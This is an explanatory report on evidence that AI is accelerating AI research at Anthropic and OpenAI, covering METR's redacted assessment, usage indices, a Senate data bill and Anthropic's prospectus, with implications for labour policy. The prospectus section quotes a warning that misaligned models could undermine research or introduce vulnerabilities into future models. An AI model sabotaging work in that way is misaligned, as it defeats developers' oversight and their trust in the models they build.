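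Cotra's last step allows for ideas becoming harder to find. As researchers find the easy improvements faster, they reach the difficult ones sooner and need more and more help to keep up the new pace. She thinks that after several months the necessary speed-up may be about ten times, which she notes is close to the 12 times in the staff polls. The match is encouraging, but both numbers are uncertain. If labour had a third of the weight in the model, the necessary speed-up would be at least 16 times, and the poll figure would look too low.

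Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up of this kind to a bubble in which a researcher lives through ten days while one day passes outside. This is different from having ten times as many staff, who would get in each other's way. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people.

### Other occupations

The evidence from Anthropic on how much AI speeds up AI researchers is a poor guide to when it will do the same for accountants. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of this evidence involves tasks with clear answers, and that it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work. A machine can check within minutes whether a new training method improves a small model, but no one can check that quickly whether an insurer was right to reject a disputed claim, because the customer may appeal and a court may take a year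 to decide.

Most jobs also include work that AI does not speed up, which limits the gain. A simple version of this argument appears in the discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity. Suppose that a researcher spends half their time on work other than coding, and that every piece of code requires a fixed amount of that other work. Even instant coding could then at most double output. The same reasoning applies to a claims handler who spends 60% of the day reading and drafting, which AI can do, and 40% on difficult telephone calls, which it cannot. The handler could process at most 2.5 times as many claims (1/0.4), however good AI becomes at the paperwork.

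AI developers are also unusual employers. They have early access to the best models, employees who know how to use them, and many more research ideas than people to test them. When their researchers become faster, they can run more experiments and have no obvious reason to employ fewer people. A firm can automate quickly and still grow, and one of the people METR interviewed attributed the acceleration mainly to hiring. An insurer with a fixed number of customers might employ fewer people if its staff became faster.

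Faster research could still affect other occupations indirectly, since employers could buy better models sooner. Forecasters disagree about how strong this effect would be. Some people expect automated AI research to transform the economy, while others are sceptical. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey in which METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events, what would follow if AI matched top human researchers. METR's assessment of Anthropic did not resolve the disagreement, because it measured scores on well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how closely these scores relate to wider practical ability.

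### The dispute over the redactions

Anthropic said it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, defended the redactions on X. In a post that Brinsa quotes from AP's reporting, he wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much", and that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He admitted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that rivals could learn from them how to speed up.

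This is the proprietary cost again, with a public-interest argument added. If a published account of what limits Anthropic's research helped five other developers overcome the same limits, AI would advance faster and everyone else would have less time to prepare. A labour ministry therefore has some reason to want that account kept from Anthropic's rivals.

METR did not endorse the reasoning. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

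The redactions matter more because the hidden evidence is hard to interpret. METR explained that much of it could plausibly be read in several ways, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. Another expert might arrive at 1.4 instead of 2 from the same data. Most auditors checking a company's cash balance would get the same figure, so readers can take one auditor's word for it. METR's task required more judgment, which makes a second opinion valuable, but nobody outside the two organisations can give one.

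According to Lorica, METR saw no clear obstacle that would keep the pace from rising further in the coming year. This may be the most important finding in the assessment, since it suggests that the pace could rise well above double. But Mowshowitz says that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. He would have liked fewer redactions but thought them worth accepting if METR could not otherwise have published the report. He also supported journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress should subpoena the company.

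On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, requested the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, writing that the information was too sensitive to share. She accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still give it to a committee in confidence, and asked it to do so by 11 December.

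Byrne has the stronger argument. White refused the committee for the same reason Anthropic withholds the redacted information from everyone else, which is that rivals could use it, but a parliamentary committee does not train AI models. A leak is possible, and an American company may worry that other legislatures will ask for the report if one gets it, but White's letter mentioned neither concern.

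The omission from the August risk report is harder for Anthropic to defend. The private sentence about the speedup plausibly exceeding a factor of two describes no method that a rival could copy. At most, rivals would have learned from it that automating research was paying off, and they could already read in the public version that research was significantly faster. By November, Anthropic was content for METR to publish a figure of about two, so it is unlikely that Anthropic left the sentence out in August because it would help competitors.

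Governments also have reasons to want such evidence early. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's research centre CSET on an expert workshop held in July 2025, calls the growing automation of AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise". The participants disagreed about how likely such a surprise was. Some people see AI's part in research as a sign that full automation is coming, and others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Anthropic's hidden data on bottlenecks would be directly relevant to that disagreement.

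### What a labour ministry could have learned

A labour ministry could have learned from the public version that forecasts based on the progress of 2024 and 2025 were probably too slow. If its advisers had expected a model able to settle disputed insurance claims in 24 months at the old pace, the wait would have been about 18 months at 1.3 times that pace, 12 months at twice the pace, and 8 months at three times. Even an 18-month wait would have been a reason to start earlier for a government that needs 22 months to set up a support programme.

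In August the ministry would have had much less information. A speed-up that was significant but below two could mean 1.3, and a wait of 18 months, or 1.97, and a wait of 12. The difference between 1.97 and 2 was the important one for the company's safety policy, but it changes the ministry's wait by only about a week. The central estimate in the private version would have been more useful to the ministry than anything Anthropic published about the threshold.

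The first detailed outside estimate reached the public in November 2026, roughly a year after the faster pace began in about October 2025. Part of this delay was unavoidable, because distinguishing a new trend from a single jump requires several models to compare. Anthropic had those models before anyone else did, and its internal models helped METR make the distinction.

The ministry would also want to know whether the acceleration will continue. Cotra thinks that if the speed-up feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation implies AI far beyond human ability within a year. If a shortage of chips for experiments soon limits the acceleration, the ministry may have several years. Anthropic redacted the details of the forecasts and the bottleneck analysis, which are the parts of the assessment most relevant to this question. The ministry could work with a statement that the company expected the pace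 to be, say, two to four times the old one by the following summer, and METR's opinion of whether that was reasonable. It would not need the technical details that a rival could use.

METR did not set out to study which occupations are at risk, and even unredacted evidence about research speed would not identify them. Tests of public models will not easily fill that gap either. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concentrated on skills relevant to AI research, and reported on 20 November that these were also getting harder to measure.

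An evaluator with the same kind of access could answer more of a ministry's questions at little extra cost. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks for Mythos 5.1, and it records when each model becomes available to most of its staff. The evaluator could add tasks from insurance, accounting and customer service, have the company run them on each new internal model from that date, and publish only the change in results since the last public model. Rivals would learn that the new model was better at handling insurance claims, but Anthropic would presumably tell insurers that a few months later anyway.

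## Figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish by choice, and a bill to collect such data

Although Anthropic withheld most of METR's key evidence in November, it publishes other information about its models by choice. Since early 2025 it has published the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the tasks people give to Claude. OpenAI has published similar research, along with figures on how its own researchers use AI and a record of how quickly its base models have improved. A bill in the US Senate would let the Labor Department collect usage data from any company willing to supply it.

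### How the Economic Index works

Anthropic samples conversations between Claude and its users and matches each one to a task in O*NET, a US Labor Department database of the tasks in each occupation. A request to check a set of accounts, for example, might count as accountants' work. Claude does much of this sorting. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic also had Claude answer the same questions about every conversation, including how complex the task was, whether it was for work and whether Claude succeeded.

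The index then divides conversations into automation and augmentation. In automation, the user gives Claude a task in a single instruction ("translate this document") or sends the result back for changes, but otherwise adds little. In augmentation, the user learns something, works through the task with Claude or gets comments on their own work. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the first paper in the series, classed 57% of more than 4 million conversations as augmentation. The augmentation share was about half in the September 2025 edition, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives 52% for November 2025 and 53% for February 2026.

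Companies that connect their own software to Claude delegate much more. In September 2025 Anthropic classed 77% of this business use as automation. The share fell sharply in the March 2026 edition, but PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how Anthropic classified workflows. A reader unaware of that change might have concluded that firms were giving work back to people.

### The June 2026 edition

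Earlier editions each relied on about a week of data, such as 5 to 12 February for Anthropic's March 2026 edition. For the latest edition, published in June, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations continuously, which reveals much faster changes. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. With data like these, an official could in principle watch a type of work move to AI within weeks.

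Anthropic also found that people delegate more when they use agents. Someone who writes a blog post with Claude in a chat typically goes back and forth 13 times. In Claude Code, where Claude works more independently, a blog post typically takes a single human prompt. Part of this gap remains when both products use the same model. The automation share could therefore rise because people switch products, even if the model doesn't improve.

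Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used more computing power than those from the worst-paid third. They used about twice as much text, and users took 1.5 times as many turns. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI is assisting these workers more than displacing them, since they stay involved.

The June edition also has the first results of a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, which links their answers to records of how they use Claude. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their own job in that time, but more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. Those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding another job.

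This optimism seems to conflict with the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over to AI. Both can be true, because the survey reached regular Claude users, most of whom have work, and not the graduates whom employers decided not to hire. The sample was also skewed, as about 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which employ 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women.

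### What usage data leave out

The index covers only Claude. If insurers move their claims work from Claude to a model from Google, the index will show a fall in claims work even though AI is doing as much of it as before. Its business data also cover only traffic that goes directly through Anthropic, so they miss firms that use Claude through another company's cloud service.

Most of the figures are shares, which can hide growth. Suppose people have 1 million work conversations a month with Claude, half of them automated, and a year later they have 3 million, 45% of them automated. The automated share has fallen, but the number of automated conversations has risen from 500,000 to 1.35 million.

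The index does not measure employment or pay. Its wage figures are government averages for the occupations that Claude matched to the conversations, and nobody can tell from the logs whether the user was an accountant or an accountant's client. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's economic impact will appear in employment and productivity statistics as much as in usage logs.

Anthropic has tried to fill part of this gap by asking employers. For *Working with AI* (2026), published in November, its economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. This fits the payroll study, although the sample is small and consists of Anthropic's customers.

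Anthropic has also reported on its own workforce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior posts made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as its use of agents grew. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Output per person rose in programming, sales and contract processing. Human attention became the bottleneck, since even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. The figure on junior hiring may be the most useful one that any developer published in 2026 for a college that trains programmers, although other employers may not resemble one fast-growing AI company.

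OpenAI's usage research has concentrated on Codex, its agent for programming and other computer work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares people with personal accounts, people with accounts through their organisations, and OpenAI's own staff. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and grew fastest outside software development. The share of individual users who asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Inside OpenAI almost everyone used Codex, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI's own use gives some idea of what other offices could look like after full adoption. But OpenAI funds and reviews the research, and the number of text fragments generated is a poor measure of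 legal work, where a shorter contract may be better.

### OpenAI's figures on its own research

OpenAI described the use of agents in its research organisation in two posts titled *Research acceleration*, dated 6 September and 18 November 2026. In the first, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Gear Live (2026), a technology site, objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and graded itself.

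| Measure | Earlier figure | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two- to four-hour tasks completed without human help | 23% in March | 46% |
| Four- to eight-hour tasks completed without human help | 13% in March | 35% |
| Median daily AI use per researcher, at list prices | Over $600 in mid-August | $2,400 |
| The same for the heaviest-using tenth of researchers | Over $7,000 in mid-August | At least $23,000 |
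| Agent workdays for each researcher's workday | 3.1 in mid-August | 5.7 |

The hours measure how long a person would need, not how long the agent took. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users. A forecast that applied one average success rate to all programmers would therefore be wrong for many of them.

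The TechRadar summary of Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) restated the lower figure, 25%, to say that agents "fail 75%" of such tasks. But the 25% includes only tasks that agents finished alone, and some of the rest may have succeeded after a person stepped in. In the September figures, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention.

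Press reports also overstated the runtime figure. The summary of Kahn's Fortune article, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), said agents did three days' work for every day a human researcher worked. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explained that the figure measures how long agents ran, not what they achieved. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds one workday to the total.

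OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Given the success rates for the two types of work, the average would be 36% if a fifth of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were code for running models. If monitoring rose to three-fifths, the average would be 57%, even though the agents were no better at either task. Such a shift may explain part of the rise from 23% to 46%, but outsiders cannot calculate how much without the task mix in both months.

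### What outsiders could calculate

Outsiders could still draw conclusions from the figures that OpenAI had not emphasised. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis by Emberson for Epoch AI, fits growth curves to the value of researchers' agent use. The table shows a similar rate, with the median value rising from $600 to $2,400 in about two months. Average runtime grew by a factor of only about 1.8 in the same period. Comparing a median with an average is rough, but the difference suggests that much of the growth in value came from more expensive AI use per hour. EconoTimes notes that a shift to costlier models could have contributed.

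On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text, so a lower loss is better. If a model always gives the correct fragment a probability of one in four, its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. Its perplexity, e raised to the power of the loss, is then 4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely options.

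METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown. In a simple version, the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to C^(−b), where C is training compute and b is a small constant. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of what is left. Starting from 1, the removable loss falls to 0.89, then 0.79, then 0.71, so each tenfold increase brings a smaller gain. A sevenfold acceleration suggests that something besides the usual growth in compute had changed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers credited Codex with helping to generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

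METR could do this calculation without working inside OpenAI. Other researchers could also check and dispute the published series, unlike the redacted evidence from METR's study of Anthropic.

They still had to take much on trust. OpenAI measured loss on its own private code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test or confirm that the models had never seen the code in training. The record alone also does not show how much of the progress came from more compute and how much from better methods, a distinction Ritchie considered crucial for judging how long fast progress can last. A sevenfold change in loss does not mean that models become useful seven times faster. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches models to do things like write code. Two models with the same loss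 could differ greatly in how well they settle insurance claims.

The success rates depend on an AI classifier that estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. The September figures left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 30 clearly succeeded, 30 clearly failed and 40 were uncertain. The published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be from 30% to 70%.

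### Which measures would be informative

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed 14 metrics for tracking the extent to which AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation. They consider the metrics most useful together, because none tracks automation perfectly. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures similar to several of these metrics.

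| Metric | Closest published figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Staff views of productivity gains | OpenAI's survey of 101 people, whose median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier agents | Whether people judge the gains correctly |
| Number and seniority of researchers | Anthropic's falling share of junior posts in technical hiring | Whether AI or a change of strategy caused the fall |
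| How researchers spend their time | OpenAI's count of workweeks by research area | How much of the time goes on checking AI's work |
| Computing as a share of research spending | OpenAI's agent use per researcher at list prices | What the agents actually cost OpenAI |
| Division of computing power between activities | Anthropic's measure of compute allocation | What the agents accomplish with their share |

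The two most promising measures for economic policy are headcount by seniority and computing's share of spending. Chan and colleagues consider both relatively straightforward to report, and employers in other industries could report them too. If a claims department spent $9 million on staff and $1 million on AI in one year, then $6 million on staff and $4 million on AI two years later, AI's share of spending rose from 10% to 40%. At an AI developer, computing's share would also rise if the company bought more chips for training, so readers would need to know how much computing power went to agents.

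Another metric, which bears even more directly on jobs, compares how well AI alone, people alone, and people working with AI do the same research tasks. An employer has a reason to keep people if they do better with AI than AI does alone, and a reason to dismiss them if they don't. Such experiments are expensive because they require skilled participants, and a company may not want to publish the results. Chan and colleagues note that a clear advantage for people with AI could undermine marketing claims about agents, while a clear advantage for AI alone could raise public concern about unemployment.

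Common definitions would also make the existing figures more useful. Anthropic's figure of six agent hours per employee hour is not comparable with OpenAI's 3.1 agent workdays, because Anthropic's covers interactive agents across the whole company while OpenAI's covers a research organisation. The companies' measures of automated research also differ. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate for tasks that researchers chose to delegate.

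Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the source of the 26% figure, also covers how well people oversee agents. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor these measures, so readers would have to take less on trust.

### The Workforce Transparency Act

On 30 April 2026, US senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (S. 4476). The bill's findings state that AI is currently changing tasks, skills and workflows rather than eliminating whole occupations, and that policymakers lack timely, standardised information about how people use it.

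Section 3 allows participation by companies that develop, deploy or offer an AI system to consumers or businesses, and by "enterprise customers" that use such a system under a negotiated contract. Both a large insurer and its AI supplier could therefore submit data. The bill excludes systems meant mainly for a company's internal use, systems for academic research and narrow technical tools. An unreleased model such as Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 would probably have been excluded, so the bill would not give a government more warning before release.

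Under section 4, participants may send the Labor Department four kinds of totals: use by broad type of task, use by state or metropolitan area, use by adult age range, and changes over time. Submission is voluntary. The data must be at least 91 days old, and the first submission may go back two years. *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026 Section-by-section* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, describes participants as continuing to submit data regularly, but the bill sets no schedule.

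Section 5 of the bill protects privacy and trade secrets by listing what participants may not send. The list includes personal data, performance data about a particular employer or customer, source code, and anything a contract forbids them to disclose. It also includes information a company has promised to protect in its own policies, so companies would have considerable control over what they submitted. Submissions would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

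Section 6 puts the Bureau of Labor Statistics in charge, working with the Census Bureau. The two agencies would run a public database and report to Congress every year, but could not attribute any figure to a particular participant. Hiding each participant's figures would be difficult with so few frontier developers, because if only two took part, each could subtract its own figures from the total and learn the other's. The section also creates a working group to improve public data that combine age and occupation, which would help researchers study the employment gap among young workers even if no AI company took part.

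Section 7 forbids federal agencies to draw an adverse inference from a company's decision not to participate. This would remove the government's part in the pressure to disclose that drives unravelling. Section 8 lets the department seek a court order against a participant that knowingly and wilfully misrepresents its data, but sets no fines.

The bill's data could be less informative about tasks than what Anthropic already publishes. Its example categories are broad, such as writing, coding and analysis, whereas the January edition of Anthropic's index distinguished more than 3,000 work tasks. A rapid rise in the use of AI for claims handling might go unnoticed within "analysis". The bill's advantage would be that it could cover more developers. Google, Meta and xAI earned no points for usage data in the last transparency index, and a labour ministry could learn much from their figures,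 in a common format, that it cannot learn from Claude's logs. But the bill gives them little reason to take part. Unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Agreements with the Labor Department

The bill would collect data on AI use without linking it to jobs. *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2025), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, proposes a way to link them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had directed the Labor Department to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub. The foundation suggested that the hub sign agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Google for anonymised usage statistics, and with firms such as ADP, LinkedIn, Revelio Labs and Indeed for data on employment, pay and hiring. Researchers could then match the two kinds of data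 by occupation.

If the use of AI systems for claims handling doubled in six months, for example, they could check whether insurers advertised fewer jobs for claims handlers over the same period. A drop would not prove that AI was the cause, but officials would know where to look. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have already combined payroll records from ADP with usage data from Anthropic, so the method works for one payroll company and one AI developer. The foundation also wants better federal surveys and a small committee of economists to analyse the data and publish regular forecasts.

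An agreement can also be more specific than the bill. The department could negotiate a delivery date, a list of tasks and several months' notice before a company stops supplying data. It would have to agree on these terms with each company separately, and any company could refuse.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry totals. They suggest metrics including the share of research spending that goes to computing and how computing power is divided between activities. These reports would cover activity inside developers, which the Senate bill leaves out, but not employment elsewhere. OpenAI favours public reporting, and wrote in its September post that "we and other companies should be required to publicly track" progress towards AI that improves itself.

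### How far voluntary publication can be relied on

Companies that publish voluntarily can choose what to disclose. Chan and colleagues expect them to share strong test results for marketing and recruitment, but warn that they might omit weak ones. Figures showing rapid growth in agent use also help advertise Codex and Claude Code. But both companies have published unflattering findings too. OpenAI reported its researchers' complaints about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement. It also disclosed that when it restricted work on its Astra model in August, other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed, which weakens its case for credit for slowing down. Anthropic reported that its customers were hiring less.

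Changes in method are a more persistent problem. OpenAI used an updated method for its comparison of March and October, so readers cannot simply combine the new figures with the success rates it published in September. Anthropic has changed how it samples and classifies conversations. These changes may all be improvements, but tracking whether automation is speeding up requires a series that measures the same thing throughout.

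A company can also stop publishing these figures. In mid-November the page for Anthropic's index still listed 26 June as its last update. OpenAI said it would keep tracking its progress but, as EconoTimes noted, gave no date for another report. A gap of a few months probably has an innocent explanation. But if a labour ministry had tied extra retraining funds to one of these series, and the company ended it just as the figures became alarming, nothing would trigger the funds.

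One company's disclosure can prompt another's without a law. Less than two weeks after OpenAI released its loss record, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own curve and described this as responding in kind. So far the exchange involves only two companies, and both want shared measures for pacing AI development, so it is weak evidence that a company without that interest would publish too.

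Opponents of a legal duty to publish can reply that it would make the information worse. Lawyers would edit reports that economists now write, and a company might stop interviewing customers if it had to publish whatever they said. A fixed rule could also keep an obsolete measure in use. A law drafted in early 2025 might have required statistics on chat conversations, just before much of the important work moved to agents. With no such law, Anthropic was free to change its methods when this happened.

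This reply is persuasive for exploratory research, such as interviews and staff surveys, which depends on people speaking openly. It is weaker for routine counts that companies already keep. Anthropic could still interview whomever it liked if it had to report use by task every quarter. The law could also let a company change its methods if it published figures for at least one period under both the old and new methods. OpenAI would then have had to publish one month's success rate calculated both ways, and readers could have linked the September figures to the November ones.

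## Anthropic's share prospectus: what investors must be told

Anthropic and OpenAI can stop publishing usage figures whenever they like, but a company that sells shares to the public must by law disclose certain facts. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Between publishing the prospectus and listing, Anthropic told investors more about what it expected from the acceleration of AI research than it had told the public in August.

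### The S-1 and materiality

Before selling shares to the US public for the first time, a company files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. Most of it is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances, its managers and its risks. The company can submit drafts confidentially, but AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that the company must publish the S-1 and every earlier draft at least 15 days before its roadshow, the round of presentations to investors. The company then files amendments until the SEC allows the sale.

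SEC staff read the filing and ask questions, but they do not check that it is true. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Instead, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue to recover losses if the registration statement contained a false statement of a material fact or left out one that the law required. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

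The US Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. For events that may never happen, the court added in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that materiality depends on both the probability of the event and its size. A 5% chance of losing half the company's revenue may therefore be material even though the certain loss of one small customer is not.

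### What Anthropic said about the pace of its research

AI research acceleration easily passes this test at Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's business plan centers on "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI. On his reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

| Date in 2026 | Source | What it said about the acceleration |
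|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic blog post | Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase |
| 14 August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI has sped up research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | First public S-1 | Models write a growing share of the code and increasingly do the research |
| 2 November | Amendment No. 1 | Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration |
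| 5 November | METR's assessment | Models are probably improving about twice as fast as before |
| 10 November | Amendment No. 2 | Anthropic has met the threshold, judging by the progress it expects |

The June figure comes from an Anthropic post reported by Fortune (2026). In the same post, Anthropic wrote that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The S-1 described the code in vaguer terms but warned that misaligned models could undermine this work or introduce vulnerabilities into future models (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

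The sentence about the threshold first appeared on 2 November, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic may have revised its estimate in the week since the first filing, or it may have reconsidered what it had to disclose. METR's team had finished its work at the company on 29 October and was about to publish its report. Omitting the threshold from the prospectus would have looked bad beside that report, which plausibly explains the timing, though there is no direct evidence for this. The SEC normally publishes its correspondence with a company some weeks after a review ends, so outsiders may later learn whether SEC staff asked for the sentence.

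In the amendment of 10 November, Anthropic said that it met the threshold on the basis of expected progress. This revealed that it expected its models to improve at least twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, which METR could not tell outsiders because Anthropic had redacted the details of METR's forecasts. Anthropic did not say how much faster, or for how long, but a labour ministry could still have used that rate as a minimum when deciding how soon to expect better models.

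The statement also carried more legal risk than the same words would in a blog post. In 1995 Congress gave companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts, but excluded initial public offerings. Under *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a company that gives an opinion in a registration statement can be liable if it does not hold that opinion, or if leaving out certain facts makes the opinion misleading.

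This liability gives a company much more to fear from sounding too optimistic than from listing a danger that never arrives, because shareholders sue when they have lost money. The result is a very long list. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common. A reader can't easily tell which of these risks the company thinks likely. Comparing successive versions of the prospectus helps, since a company has little reason to add a warning within a week unless something has changed.

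### Jobs, customers and regulation

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) points out that the prospectus presents job displacement as a possible cost to Anthropic. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of workers losing their skills. Nolan quotes a broader warning that AI could concentrate wealth "both within and between countries".

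Anthropic's earlier public warnings about jobs were more specific than the prospectus, so anyone who had followed them had little to learn from it on the subject. In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. An Anthropic report published later that year, quoted in Entrepreneur's *The CEO of a $183 Billion AI Startup*, said that automation by the company's business customers might disrupt labour markets. Co-founder Jack Clark called for "some kind of policy response".

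The customer figures were more useful. At the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. More than 1,900 of them had brought in over $1 million, and about 250 over $10 million. Net revenue retention, which compares what customers pay now with what the same customers paid a year earlier, was about 900%. For most companies, 120% would be a good result. At 900%, a group of customers that paid $1 million a year earlier now pays about $9 million.

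This bears on the adoption lag, the time between a model's release and the first large job cuts. A ninefold rise in a year suggests that firms that start using Claude soon use it much more. If an office worker costs $100,000 a year, each of the 250 largest customers is spending at least as much on Claude as 100 office workers would cost. But it may be spending that money in addition to its wage bill.

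Anthropic's spending plans are further evidence of how much demand it expects. Rijo reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later, and that it had signed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is roughly 13 years of revenue at the latest quarter's rate. These contracts are better evidence than a speech about demand, because they will be very expensive if the demand never comes. Some of the computing power will train models rather than serve customers, so the total is a poor forecast of how much work AI will take over.

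On regulation, the filing describes what governments might do to Anthropic. Nolan covers its warnings about possible nationalisation and about a dispute with the Pentagon, which designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow certain military uses of its models. Before the filing came out, Gizmodo cited a CNBC report that the prospectus would also treat the backlash against AI as a key risk. Job losses probably matter to shareholders mainly because of this backlash, since angry voters can bring about taxes, restrictions or bans.

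Anthropic also warned that its statements about the risks of AI "may be used against us in litigation". A company worried about this has a reason to publish fewer studies of job losses, because each one could be used as evidence that it knew what its products would do.

### Who learned when

Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC, but the notice gave no price or figures. The public version came 21 weeks later. Part of the prospectus leaked before then, and Nolan's *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (2026), published in Fortune on 29 September, described the company's losses and growth.

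Large investors also had earlier access to the company. According to Gizmodo's account of the CNBC report, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, was answering questions from would-be investors in San Francisco before the prospectus was public. US law allows such meetings with big institutions. A pension fund could therefore ask about customers and growth weeks before a union or a college could read the figures. The SEC had the draft throughout, but its job is to protect investors, and nothing in the process would have led it to alert a labour ministry.

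### Other developers

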